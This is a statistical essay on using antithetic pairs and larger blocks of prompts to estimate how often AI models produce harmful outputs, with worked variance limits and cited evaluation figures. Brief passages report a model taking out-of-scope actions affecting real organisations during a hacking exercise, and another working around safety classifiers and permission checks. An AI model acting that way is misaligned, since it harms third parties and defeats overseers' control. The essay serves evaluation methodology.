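# Antithetic paired sampling for estimating how often an AI model produces harmful outputs

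## What a harmful-output rate is and where its uncertainty comes from

Antithetic sampling estimates an average from random cases drawn in pairs. When one member of a pair gives a high result, the other tends to give a low one, so the mean of the two usually lies nearer the true average than the mean of two unrelated cases would. Statisticians have long used the technique in simulation. In AI safety testing, the average is the rate at which a model gives harmful responses, which developers and outside testers have to estimate from a limited number of prompts. Few published studies have tested antithetic prompts on harmful outputs, so most of what we can say about them follows from general statistics. How much they can reduce the uncertainty in an estimated rate depends on where that uncertainty comes from.

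### Defining the rate

The *target distribution* specifies which prompts the harmful-output rate covers and how often each occurs. It might describe a month of a chatbot's ordinary traffic or a collection of requests for help with weapons, and the same model will have very different rates on the two. A tester draws a prompt X from this distribution and sends it to the model. The response is also random, because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and normally picks each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. A judge, sometimes a person but often another language model, then labels the response harmful (Y = 1) or not harmful (Y = 0). The harmful-output rate p is the probability that Y = 1 when both prompt and response are random.

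The *prompt-level failure probability* h(x) is the probability that a randomly sampled response from the model to prompt x is harmful. The rate p is the average of h over the target distribution, written p = E[h(X)].

The rate for a single exercise, h(x), is easy to confuse with the rate across exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, set for the model Claude Mythos 5 with live internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise, with effects on real people and organizations. That percentage estimates h(x) for this one exercise. A thousand further runs would estimate h(x) more precisely but would not reduce the uncertainty about the rate over other exercises.

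### The interval for independent prompts

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts independently, takes one response to each, and finds 10 harmful. The mean of the 1,000 zeros and ones is 0.01, so the estimated rate is 1%. The variance of a single outcome is its average squared distance from the mean, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals p(1 − p), here 0.0099. Averaging n independent outcomes divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

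√(0.0099 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0031, or 0.31 percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged testers to publish the standard error at a time when most scores for language models had no margin of error. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, here from 0.38% to 1.62%. If many testers repeated the evaluation with fresh prompts, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate, as long as the sample is large and the prompts are independent.

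When failures are rare, a sample is large only if it contains many failures. The standard error as a fraction of the failure rate is then roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures, so ten failures leave a relative error of about 32% whether they came from 1,000 prompts or from 100,000. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size takes about ten million prompts.

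### Rates in 2026 reports

Published rates on harmful requests are mostly well above that. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It gives the share of harmless responses or refusals, and the failure rates in the table are calculated from those shares.

| Test | Prompts | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
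| Election-related misuse, developer interface | 300 prompts | 0.33% (± 0.66 points) |
| Harmful requests, developer interface, no system prompt | 16 policy areas, seven languages | 5.33% (± 0.73 points) |
| Harmful requests, claude.ai with its system prompt | 16 policy areas, seven languages | 0.47% (± 0.08 points) |
| Malicious coding requests (share not refused) | 61 prompts, 10 runs each | 9.7% |

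The election figure corresponds to one harmful response in 300. The ordinary interval around this estimate extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate. An exact interval from the binomial distribution runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%, so the true rate could be more than five times the estimate.

The figures for the 16 policy areas show how much p depends on things other than the model's training. The system prompt, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation on claude.ai, cuts the rate by a factor of eleven. Anthropic also made its grading deliberately strict, and many of the responses that counted as failures discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. A more lenient judge would have produced a lower p from the same text. Under the formula for independent prompts, the two margins would imply different sample sizes, about 3,600 and 28,000 responses.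 Either the number of responses differed or Anthropic computed the margins in another way, so a reader cannot safely infer the sample size from a margin.

Outside testers who deliberately attack models find rates in the same range. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by Gray Swan, a company that tests safeguards, the chance that a single attempt extracts help with chemical weapons is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. Rates in everyday use can be far lower. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That is a different kind of failure, but the figure gives an idea of the scale. A p between a few tenths of a percent and ten percent is normal for tests made up of harmful requests, and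 a p below one in 10,000 is quite possible where most requests are innocent.

### Prompt variation and response variation

The variance p(1 − p) has two sources. Some prompts are more dangerous than others, and the response to any given prompt is partly luck. The law of total variance separates them exactly:

p(1 − p) = Var[h(X)] + E[h(X)(1 − h(X))].

Var[h(X)] is the *prompt variation*, which is how much the failure probability varies across prompts in the target distribution. The other term is the *response variation*, the average variance that remains once the prompt is fixed.

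The same p can come from very different mixtures of prompt variation and response variation. In a concentrated case, 2% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, so the rate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%. Prompt variation is then 0.0049 and response variation is 0.0050. In a diffuse case, every prompt fails 1% of the time, which gives the same rate, but prompt variation is zero and response variation is 0.0099. A tester who takes one response per prompt cannot tell the two cases apart, and the standard error is the same in both.

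The diffuse and concentrated cases differ when the tester runs each prompt several times. Miller shows that with K responses to each of n prompts, the variance of the estimate is (prompt variation + response variation / K) / n. In the diffuse case, collecting ten responses to each of 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error from 0.31 to 0.10 points, the same as collecting one response to each of 10,000 different prompts. In the concentrated case, the standard error only falls to 0.23 points, because repeating prompts doesn't reduce the error that comes from which prompts happened to be sampled.

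If the model generates its responses independently, pairing antithetic prompts can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from variation between prompts. In the diffuse case there is no such variation, so pairing the prompts doesn't help. Any gain there would have to come from coupling the randomness of the responses.

Real models seem to mix the two cases. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 plainly worded harmful requests and collected 10,000 responses to each from five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it sampled 10,000 responses per request at random, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Many prompts therefore have a low but nonzero failure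 probability. These prompts don't necessarily account for most of p, because a prompt that fails half the time adds 5,000 times as much to p as one that fails once in 10,000 responses, yet a count of requests with at least one failure treats them alike.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature to remove response variation. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. In one of his examples, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, dropping the temperature to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In another, it shifts the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. The shift could be drastic for rare harms. In the diffuse case, the most likely response to every prompt is probably harmless, so the measured rate at temperature zero might well be zero.

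### Prompts that fail together

The analysis so far assumed independent prompts, but test sets often break that assumption. Writing thousands of distinct prompts by hand is slow, so authors use templates, such as a role-play frame with a slot for the forbidden request. Prompts built from the same template tend to succeed or fail together at getting past the model's training to refuse.

Covariance measures this tendency. It is the average product of two outcomes' distances from their mean, which for harmful-or-not outcomes equals the probability that both fail minus p². At a rate of 1%, two independent prompts both fail once in 10,000 draws, so the covariance is zero. Now suppose the concentrated case applies to whole templates, so that 2% of templates produce prompts that fail half the time and the rest produce prompts that never fail. Two prompts from the same template then both fail with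 probability 0.02 × 0.25, or once in 200 draws. The covariance is 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049, and dividing it by the variance of a single outcome, 0.0099, gives a correlation of 0.49 on a scale from −1 to 1.

When prompts come in groups of m with correlation ρ inside each group, the variance of the estimated rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent prompts. If the 1,000 prompts of the earlier example came from 100 such templates with ten prompts each, this factor would be about 5.5. The standard error would be 0.73 points instead of 0.31, and the 1,000 prompts would be as informative as 183 independent ones. About 13% of evaluations with this design would include no bad template and so have no failures. With 1,000 independent prompts and the same rate, the chance of no failures is about one in 23,000.

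Mathematics problems provide evidence that failures cluster in this way. Kim and colleagues generated roughly 100,000 versions of each of several school-level word problems by changing names and numbers, and counted a version as failed when most of a model's repeated answers were wrong. In a juggling problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred in versions where the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A single value accounted for 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures on another problem and 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's on a third. Majority voting filters out most response variation, so these patterns reflect differences in how hard the prompts are. The pattern was much weaker for some other pairs of model and problem, and the study measured wrong answers rather than harmful outputs. It also suggests that the template may be the wrong unit for grouping prompts, because prompts that share a difficult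 detail fail together while others from the same template succeed.

Similar meaning is also a poor guide to how prompts will behave. Angell and colleagues found that innocuous rewordings of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. A tester therefore has to measure the correlation within a group of prompts rather than infer it from their wording.

The standard remedy is the clustered standard error. The tester subtracts the overall mean from each outcome, adds up the differences within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, and divides by n² to get the variance. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, while the ordinary formula gave 0.44. On MGSM, which puts the same mathematics questions in several languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. On RACE-H they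 were 0.51 and 0.46, so grouping does not always increase the standard error much.

Repeated runs of one prompt also form a group. Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests ran 61 prompts ten times each, giving 610 results. If all 610 were independent, the margin around the 9.7% would be about 2.4 points. If each prompt either always or never produced a harmful output, the margin would be 7.4 points, because repeat runs would add no information beyond the first 61 results. The correct margin lies between the two, depending on how much h(x) varies from prompt to prompt.

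The formula also allows a negative correlation. If prompts in a group were less likely to produce harmful outputs when others in the group did, ρ would be negative, the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ would drop below one, and the same 1,000 prompts would give a narrower interval than independent ones. Antithetic sampling is an attempt to build such groups.

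## How a pair lowers the variance, and the limit for yes-or-no outcomes

The smallest group of dependent prompts is a pair. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the outcomes of its two members. In an *antithetic pair*, each member taken by itself follows the target distribution, but the two depend on each other in a way that makes their results tend to offset. Each outcome therefore has mean p and variance p(1 − p), and the mean of the pair, (Y₁ + Y₂)/2, has expected value p. The dependence adds no bias. It changes only the variance, which is

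¼ [Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₂) + 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₂)] = p(1 − p)(1 + ρ)/2,

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. For two independent prompts the variance is p(1 − p)/2. Dividing the first by the second leaves 1 + ρ. This is the *variance ratio*, the variance of the dependent design divided by that of the same number of independent prompts.

An evaluation with n prompts in n/2 independent pairs has variance p(1 − p)(1 + ρ)/n, so the same ratio, 1 + ρ, holds for the whole evaluation. This ratio is the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ from the previous section with m = 2. At ρ = −0.5 the variance halves, so 1,000 paired prompts give the same variance as 2,000 independent ones.

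Hashemi, Lee and Makur point out in *Strong Antithetic Variates* that adding an antithetic partner to each of n independent draws can never raise the variance, but the enlarged sample requires 2n evaluations. In a test for harmful outputs, each partner needs its own response from the model and its own verdict from the judge, so the fair comparison is with 2n independent prompts, which can give a lower variance than n pairs. *Antithetic variables I*, a set of university lecture notes, allows for a different comparison when the second member of a pair takes much less work to produce than the first.

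Hammersley and Morton (1956) introduced the method in *A new Monte Carlo technique* and used a similar measure of efficiency, the product of the variance and the labour spent, where smaller is better. In one of their examples, the variance fell by a factor of four million while the labour rose sixteenfold, a 250,000-fold gain in efficiency. Gains that large are impossible for rare harmful outputs because the outcome is yes-or-no.

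### Two draws from one random number

Hammersley and Morton's pair starts from a *uniform number* U, a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let X be a numerical quantity and F its distribution function, so that F(x) is the probability that X is at most x. The inverse function F⁻¹ turns a uniform number into a draw of X. For example, U = 0.3 gives the value below which 30% of draws fall. Since 1 − U is also spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two draws

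X₁ = F⁻¹(U) and X₂ = F⁻¹(1 − U)

both follow F. When X₁ is at the 30th percentile, X₂ is at the 70th. For a normal distribution with mean zero, X₂ is simply −X₁.

*Living on the Edge* (Casarin, Craiu and colleagues, 2021) defines the partner as X₂ = F⁻¹(1 − F(X₁)), which starts from the first draw instead of from U. Hashemi and colleagues show that this version preserves the distribution if no single value of X has a positive probability. Without that condition, the estimate can be badly biased. Suppose X is 1 (harmful) with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Then F(0) = 0.99, the partner of 0 is F⁻¹(0.01) = 0, and no value of X₁ has 1 as its partner. The second member of every pair would be harmless, so the estimated rate would on average be half the true one. Drawing U first avoids the problem, because X₁ is then 1 when U is above 0.99 and X₂ is 1 when U is below 0.01.

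Suppose for now that one uniform random number u determines both the prompt and the response, and let g(u) be the outcome. A later section describes how a sampler can produce prompts from uniform numbers.

The construction works best when g is monotone, which means that it never falls as u rises, or never rises. To see why, take a second uniform number V that is independent of U. Multiplying out the brackets shows that

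2 Cov[g(U), g(1 − U)] = E{[g(U) − g(V)] × [g(1 − U) − g(1 − V)]}.

Suppose g never decreases. If U is larger than V, the first bracket is zero or positive. The second bracket is then zero or negative, because 1 − U is smaller than 1 − V. If U is smaller than V, the signs swap. The product is therefore never positive, so neither is the covariance.

For a monotone outcome, no other pairing gives a lower covariance than U and 1 − U. Suppose a tester has two copies of the same list of values and must match them one to one so that the sum of the products is as small as possible. If two values a > a′ from the first list have partners b > b′, swapping the partners lowers the sum by (a − a′)(b − b′). Such swaps keep lowering the sum until the largest value in one list is matched with the smallest in the other, the second largest with the second smallest, and so on, which is the matching that U and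 1 − U produce. This result is called the rearrangement inequality, and Casarin and colleagues trace its role in antithetic sampling to work by Hoeffding and Fréchet in the 1940s and 1950s.

Fréchet's version concerns events, so it applies directly to failures. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both occur is at least the larger of a + b − 1 and zero. The pair U and 1 − U reaches this lower limit for the events U < a and 1 − U < b, whatever the values of a and b. Casarin and colleagues explain that the corresponding limit for three or more draws is not a valid distribution, which makes larger blocks harder to design.

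The lowest possible covariance may still be close to zero. *Antithetic variables I* applies pairing to two problems with monotone outcomes. In the first, estimating the average of sin U, the correlation within a pair is −0.99 and pairing removes 99% of the variance. In the second, estimating the probability that a standard normal variable Z exceeds 2 (about 2.3%), pairing Z with −Z gives a correlation of −0.023 and reduces the variance by only 2.3%.

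Hashemi and colleagues prove a minimum gain under a condition stronger than monotonicity. If g(Z) rises by at least c for every unit that Z rises, the covariance within a pair is at most −c²τ, where τ, the *antithetic index*, is the negative of the covariance between Z and its antithetic partner. The index equals the variance of Z when the distribution is symmetric and is smaller when the distribution is skewed. For the exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side, it is 64.5% of the variance, and for some more skewed distributions it is close to zero. A harmful-or-harmless outcome is flat everywhere except where it jumps from 0 to 1, so c and the guaranteed gain are both zero.

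Antithetic pairs work well in some AI systems whose outputs vary continuously. A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. In *Antithetic Noise in Diffusion Models*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired each sample of starting noise with its negation and found that the resulting images were strongly negatively correlated across datasets and model architectures. A pixel can be brighter or darker than average, and the partner image can offset either deviation. But when p is 1%, a harmless response (Y = 0) is only 0.01 below the average, so it can offset very little of a harmful response's deviation above it.

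### The odd and even parts of an outcome

Monotonicity is sufficient for pairing to do no harm, but it is not necessary. An exact criterion comes from splitting the outcome into two parts according to what happens when u becomes 1 − u:

- the even part, gₑ(u) = [g(u) + g(1 − u)]/2, which stays the same;
- the odd part, gₒ(u) = [g(u) − g(1 − u)]/2, which changes sign.

The two parts add up to g. The odd part averages zero over all u, since its value at u cancels its value at 1 − u. The product of the two parts also changes sign when u is replaced by 1 − u, so it averages zero too. The parts are therefore uncorrelated, and Var(g) = Var(gₑ) + Var(gₒ).

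The mean of an antithetic pair is [g(U) + g(1 − U)]/2, which is exactly the even part. Its variance is therefore Var(gₑ), with no contribution from the odd part. The mean of two independent draws has variance [Var(gₑ) + Var(gₒ)]/2. Pairing thus removes the odd part entirely and doubles what the even part contributes, and the variance ratio is

2 Var(gₑ) / [Var(gₑ) + Var(gₒ)].

The ratio is below 1 only if the odd part has a larger variance than the even part. If the outcome is entirely even, the ratio is 2, its maximum.

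The balance between the even and odd parts depends on what the tester measures as well as on the random input. *DiffImaginE* (2026), a method for verifying entity types with a diffusion model, compares the model's errors under different candidate types. Each error contains a large term that depends only on the size of the random noise, so it is the same for a noise sample and its negation. Pairing would barely reduce the variance of a single error dominated by this even term. But the term is also the same for every candidate type, so it cancels when the method compares types. The remaining difference is mostly odd, so pairing reduces its variance.

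When failures are rare, the variance splits almost equally between the even and odd parts. Suppose the model fails only when u is above 0.99. There, g is 1 and both parts are ½. When u is below 0.01, g is 0, the even part is ½ and the odd part is −½. Everywhere else both parts are zero. The average square of each part is therefore 0.02 × ¼ = 0.005. The odd part has mean zero, so its variance is also 0.005. The even part has mean 0.01, so its variance is 0.005 − 0.0001 = 0.0049. Pairing removes the odd part's variance and doubles the even part's, which gives a variance ratio of 0.0098/0.0099, or about 0.99.

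### The floor for rare failures

No cleverer pairing can improve on that figure. Two failures cannot coincide less often than never, so the covariance, which is the probability that both fail minus p², is at least −p². Dividing by p(1 − p) gives, for p up to one half,

ρ ≥ −p/(1 − p), and a variance ratio of at least (1 − 2p)/(1 − p).

When p is above one half, some pairs must contain two failures. The same argument then applies to the harmless responses, with 1 − p in place of p.

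The table gives the best result that any pairing can achieve. The last column converts the variance ratio into a number of prompts.

| Harmful-output rate p | Lowest variance ratio | Interval width relative to independent prompts | Independent prompts that match 1,000 paired ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | no finite number |
| 20% | 0.750 | 86.6% | 1,333 |
| 10% | 0.889 | 94.3% | 1,125 |
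| 1% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 1,010 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 99.95% | 1,001 |

At a failure rate of 50%, one member of every pair fails and the other does not, so every evaluation gives exactly the right answer. At a failure rate of 1%, the variance falls by at most about 1% and the confidence interval narrows by at most 0.5%. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts and ten failures, the margin would shrink from 0.617 to 0.614 percentage points at best.

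The possible reduction in variance is small because an antithetic design can only prevent double failures, where both members of a pair fail, and these are already rare under independent sampling. If a tester arranges 1,000 independent prompts into 500 arbitrary pairs and p is 1%, the expected number of double failures is 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05, so about one evaluation in twenty contains one.

The rates in recent reports allow slightly larger gains, but still small ones. Pairing could narrow the interval by at most 3.1% at the 5.7% success rate per attempt that Gray Swan recorded against Gemini 4 Neon, and by at most 0.17% at the 0.33% failure rate in Anthropic's election test. By Hammersley and Morton's measure of efficiency, pairing at a harmful-output rate of 1% is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 1% to the labour of the evaluation, and designing a sampler for pairs could easily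 add more.

Snijders (1984) examined pairing specifically for probabilities in *Antithetic Variates for Monte Carlo Estimation of Probabilities*. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026), which uses antithetic draws inside a more elaborate simulation method, notes that they usually bring little improvement when the outcome is discontinuous, as it is when it jumps between 0 and 1. For a simple pair, the limit in the table comes from the rarity of the outcome. The jump alone can't explain it, because the outcome also jumps at p = 50%, where pairing can remove all of the variance.

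### When both members fail

The floor describes the best case, where a failing prompt never has a failing partner. The worst case is much further from independence. Suppose again that p is 1%, but half the failures lie at each end of the range, where u is below 0.005 or above 0.995. This could happen if u orders prompts by length and the model fails on very short and very long ones. Whenever U falls in one of these regions, 1 − U falls in the other, so both members of a pair fail or neither does. Then ρ = 1 and the variance doubles. The 1,000 paired prompts give only the precision of 500 independent ones, and the interval is 41% wider than with 1,000 independent prompts.

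| Failures at p = 1% | Correlation ρ | Variance ratio | Standard error with 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at one end of U | −0.010 | 0.99 | 0.313 points |
| Half at each end of U | 1 | 2 | 0.445 points |

Intermediate cases follow from one number. Let c be the probability that a failing prompt's partner also fails. The probability of a double failure is then pc, and the variance ratio is

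1 + (c − p)/(1 − p).

Pairing leaves the variance unchanged when c equals p, because a failure on one prompt then provides no information about its partner. At p = 1%, even the best possible value of c, zero, lowers the variance by only about 1% compared with independent prompts. The variance rises by about 1% if c is 2%, and by about 9% if c is 10%. The tester therefore risks a large loss for a tiny gain and needs very good reason to believe that the partners of failing prompts are safe.

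A different pairing works when the failures are at both ends of the range. If the tester adds ½ to U and subtracts 1 whenever the result exceeds 1, a failing prompt at 0.003 has a harmless partner at 0.503. This gives the lowest variance possible for paired yes-or-no outcomes. But if the failures lay in two equally wide strips around 0.2 and 0.7, the same pairing would double the variance compared with independent sampling. Casarin and colleagues explain that, for outcomes that are not monotone, early theorems described the transformations that minimize the variance but provided no practical way to sample from them. A tester would have to know roughly where the failures are before choosing a pairing, and finding them is often a purpose of the evaluation.

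### Random responses and graded scores

So far, one uniform number has determined both prompt and response. In an ordinary evaluation the tester pairs only the prompts, and the model generates its two responses independently. Given prompts X₁ and X₂, both responses are then harmful with probability h(X₁)h(X₂). Averaging over pairs and subtracting p² gives

Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = Cov[h(X₁), h(X₂)].

The luck of the individual responses has dropped out, which is why pairing prompts can offset only the variation between them. If ρₕ is the correlation between h(X₁) and h(X₂), the correlation between the outcomes is

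ρ = ρₕ × Var[h(X)] / [p(1 − p)].

The fraction on the right is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between prompts.

This share is zero in the diffuse case of the previous section. In the concentrated case, where 2% of prompts fail half the time, it is 0.0049/0.0099, or 49%. Pairing every dangerous prompt with a safe one makes the covariance −0.0001 and lowers the variance by the same 1% as before. Pairing dangerous prompts only with each other makes ρ 0.49 and raises the variance by 49%.

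Response variation also reduces the gain at high rates. Suppose prompts' failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that p is 50%, and each prompt is paired with its opposite, so that one that fails 80% of the time goes with one that fails 20% of the time. The correlation ρₕ is −1, but the variance ratio is still ⅔. The total variance is ¼, of which prompt variation accounts for 1/12, and pairing cannot reduce the rest.

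Taking K responses to each prompt makes pairing look more powerful, because the repeats shrink the response variation. With n prompts, the variance of the estimate becomes

{Var[h(X)] × (1 + ρₕ) + response variation / K} / n.

In a mild version of the diffuse case, the prompt-level failure probability is spread evenly between 0% and 2%, and each prompt is paired with its exact opposite. With one response per prompt, pairing lowers the variance by 0.3%. With 100 responses per prompt, it lowers the variance by 25% compared with 100 responses to each of the same number of independent prompts. For the same total number of responses, using 100 times as many independent prompts with one response each would give almost exactly the same precision as the pairs. Combining pairing with repetition is therefore useful mainly when new prompts are hard to produce and responses are easy to generate.

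Replacing the yes-or-no verdict with a graded score still leaves a floor on the correlation when most responses score zero. Suppose a judge scores harm from 0 to 1 and gives a nonzero score to a fraction a of responses. The product of two scores cannot be negative, so the covariance within a pair is at least minus the square of the mean score. For a up to one half, the correlation therefore cannot go below −a/(1 − a). This is the binary floor with a in place of p, and it applies however finely the judge grades the harmful responses. If 2% of responses receive a nonzero score, pairing can reduce the variance by at most about 2%. If those nonzero scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the limit is 1.5%, because differences in severity add variance that pairing cannot remove.

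This limit does not apply to a score that also varies among harmless responses. If the score followed the exponential distribution, Hashemi and colleagues' figure for that distribution implies a correlation as low as −0.645 and a variance ratio of 0.355. However, the average of such a score is not the harmful-output rate. It could fall because a model's harmless responses became slightly more cautious, even if the model produced harmful outputs just as often.

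### Comparing two models with the same random numbers

Evaluators often want to know which of two models fails more often, and by how much. They then estimate a difference between rates, and the sign of the useful correlation reverses:

Var(Y_A − Y_B) = Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B) − 2 Cov(Y_A, Y_B).

A positive covariance between two systems' results lowers the variance of their difference. The usual technique, called *common random numbers*, gives both systems the same random inputs so that much of the random variation cancels in the subtraction.

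Rarity is far less of an obstacle when estimating the difference between two models' failure rates, because rare failures can be strongly positively correlated even though they cannot be strongly negatively correlated. For example, model A might fail on 1% of prompts and model B on 0.5%, with A failing on every prompt where B fails. The variance of the difference is then 0.005, compared with 0.0149 for independent outcomes, a reduction of two thirds. Two versions of the same model may well share many of their failures.

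*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) extended this idea from prompts to responses. At each step, the sampler takes the logarithm of every candidate token's probability, adds a separate random number to it, and picks the token with the largest total. Both models receive the same prompt and the same random numbers. If they assign the same probabilities, they choose the same token, so two identical models would give identical responses. Each model by itself still produces every response with its usual probability. The evaluator only has to run both models with the same random seed, which takes no extra computation. The method as tested requires both models to use the same set of tokens.

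For a given question, sharing random numbers between two models lowers the variance of the difference in their scores by twice the covariance between the scores. The team measured the effect on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, asking each question ten times with different seeds. When they compared the one- and three-billion-parameter versions of Llama on the computer science questions, shared random numbers reached the same error, about 3.4 percentage points, with 40% fewer samples. The reduction reached 75% for sufficiently similar models and disappeared for very different ones, whose scores were essentially uncorrelated. These tests measured correct answers from fairly small open models. The same algebra applies to harmful outputs, but the reduction would depend on how often the two models fail together.

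Shared random numbers leave the difference between two rates unchanged on average, but they can alter other comparisons. Suppose a prompt has two answers, and model A gives the better one 40% of the time and model B 50% of the time. With separate random numbers, A beats B in 20% of comparisons and B beats A in 30%. With shared random numbers, A never wins, because B also gives the better answer whenever A does. B wins 10% of the time, and the rest are ties. The gap between the win rates is 10 points either way, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that sharing random numbers can change the rankings of three or more models.

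They also found such a change in practice when a stronger model judged responses to 500 questions from users of a public chatbot platform. The eight-billion-parameter Llama tied for first place with a compressed version of itself when the models used separate random numbers, but ranked first alone when they shared them. An evaluator who asks a judge which of two responses is more harmful should therefore state whether the models shared their random numbers.

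Some papers on diffusion language models use the word "antithetic" for shared random numbers, which can mislead readers. These models generate text by filling in masked tokens rather than writing from left to right. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one with a method that repeatedly estimates the difference between scores from the current model and a fixed reference model. They give both models the same random masks and call this "antithetic sampling", although their theorem assumes a positive correlation. The variance of their estimate was 2.2 with sharing and 2,183.7 without it. Performance after training changed much less. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 82.8 with sharing and 82.0 without. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the word the same way.

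If a tester estimating a single model's rate used the same random numbers for the prompt and response in both members of a pair, they would be running the same test twice. The two results would have a correlation of 1, which would double the variance of the estimated rate compared with the same number of independent tests.

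## Blocks larger than two and what Kullback-Leibler optimality means

Pairing helps little at low failure rates because a failure on one prompt can rule out a failure on only one other. In a block of twenty, a failure can rule out failures on nineteen others, so the total gain is larger.

### The smallest variance of a block

Let N be the number of failures in a block of d prompts. If every prompt follows the target distribution, N has mean dp, however the prompts depend on each other. But N is a whole number, so it has to vary unless dp is whole too. It varies least when it takes only the two whole numbers on either side of dp. Let k be dp rounded down and f the fractional part, so that dp = k + f. Then N equals k + 1 with probability f and k with probability 1 − f, and its variance is

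f(1 − f).

No design can have a variance below f(1 − f). No whole number lies between k and k + 1, so the product (N − k)(N − k − 1) is never negative. Its mean, Var(N) − f(1 − f), therefore can't be negative either.

For d independent prompts, N has variance dp(1 − p). The lowest possible variance ratio for a block is therefore f(1 − f) / [dp(1 − p)]. When dp is below 1, f equals dp and the ratio simplifies to

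(1 − dp)/(1 − p).

A block reaches this floor if it never contains more than one failure. For d = 2 the formula gives the floor for pairs. The table shows larger blocks at a harmful-output rate of 1%.

| Block size d | Expected failures per block | Lowest variance ratio | Interval width relative to independent prompts | Independent prompts that match 1,000 blocked ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 99.5% | 1,010 |
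| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 95.3% | 1,100 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.81 | 89.9% | 1,238 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 71.1% | 1,980 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0% | no finite number |

Halving the variance takes blocks of about 1/(2p) prompts, and removing nearly all of it takes about 1/p. At a rate of p = 0.1%, these block sizes are 500 and 1,000. Smaller blocks could help a lot at higher rates. For the 5.7% success rate that Gray Swan recorded against Gemini 4 Neon, blocks of ten could cut the variance by up to 54%, compared with 6% for pairs.

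The correlation ρ between any two members of a block can be no more negative than in a pair, where the limit is −0.0101 when p is 1%. But in the variance ratio for a block of size d, 1 + (d − 1)ρ, the correlation is multiplied by 1 for a pair and by 19 for a block of twenty.

For blocks larger than 1/p, the floor rises and falls as block size increases. At p = 1% it is zero for blocks of 100, 0.17 for blocks of 150 and zero again for blocks of 200. Fishman and Huang (1980) pointed out in *Antithetic Variates Revisited* that for discrete outcomes a smaller sample can therefore be considerably better than a larger one. A tester doesn't know which block sizes make the floor zero, though, because p is the rate being estimated. If the true rate is 0.5%, the floor for blocks of 100 is 0.50.

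When dp is at most 1, only one joint distribution of the outcomes reaches the floor, in which at most one member fails and all members are equally likely to fail. For larger dp there are usually many, as Cossette, Marceau and colleagues (2025) show in *Extremal negative dependence and the strongly Rayleigh property*. The choice among them can matter when some verdicts are missing. Suppose p is 50% and exactly two prompts fail in every block of four. In one design, either the first two fail or the last two do. In another, all six possible pairs are equally likely to fail. Both have zero variance. But if the judge returns no usable verdict on the last two prompts, the first design leaves two prompts that always agree, with a variance ratio of 2, while the second leaves a ratio of ⅔. Cossette and colleagues prove that the most random design that reaches the floor (the one with maximum entropy)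 always has a strong form of negative dependence, which also holds for any part of the block.

### One prompt from each of twenty topics

Suppose the target distribution covers twenty equally common topics. The model fails on 20% of the prompts in one topic and on none in the others, so p is 1%. A tester forms each block by drawing one random prompt from every topic and shuffling the order. Each member of the shuffled block is equally likely to come from any topic, so it follows the target distribution.

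Every block contains exactly one prompt from the dangerous topic, so N is 1 with probability 20% and otherwise 0. Its variance is 0.16, compared with 0.198 for twenty independent prompts. The ratio of 0.81 is the minimum for blocks of twenty. With 1,000 prompts in 50 blocks, the standard error falls from 0.31 to 0.28 percentage points. The design reduces the variance by fixing the number of prompts from the dangerous topic at 50, whereas in an independent sample of 1,000 that number would have a standard deviation of about 7.

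The tester only needs to know that failures are likely to depend on topic, not which topic is dangerous. The gain shrinks quickly if the same failures are spread over more topics.

| Topics in which the model fails | Failure rate in those topics | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.91 |
| 5 | 4% | 0.97 |
| 20 | 1% | 1 |

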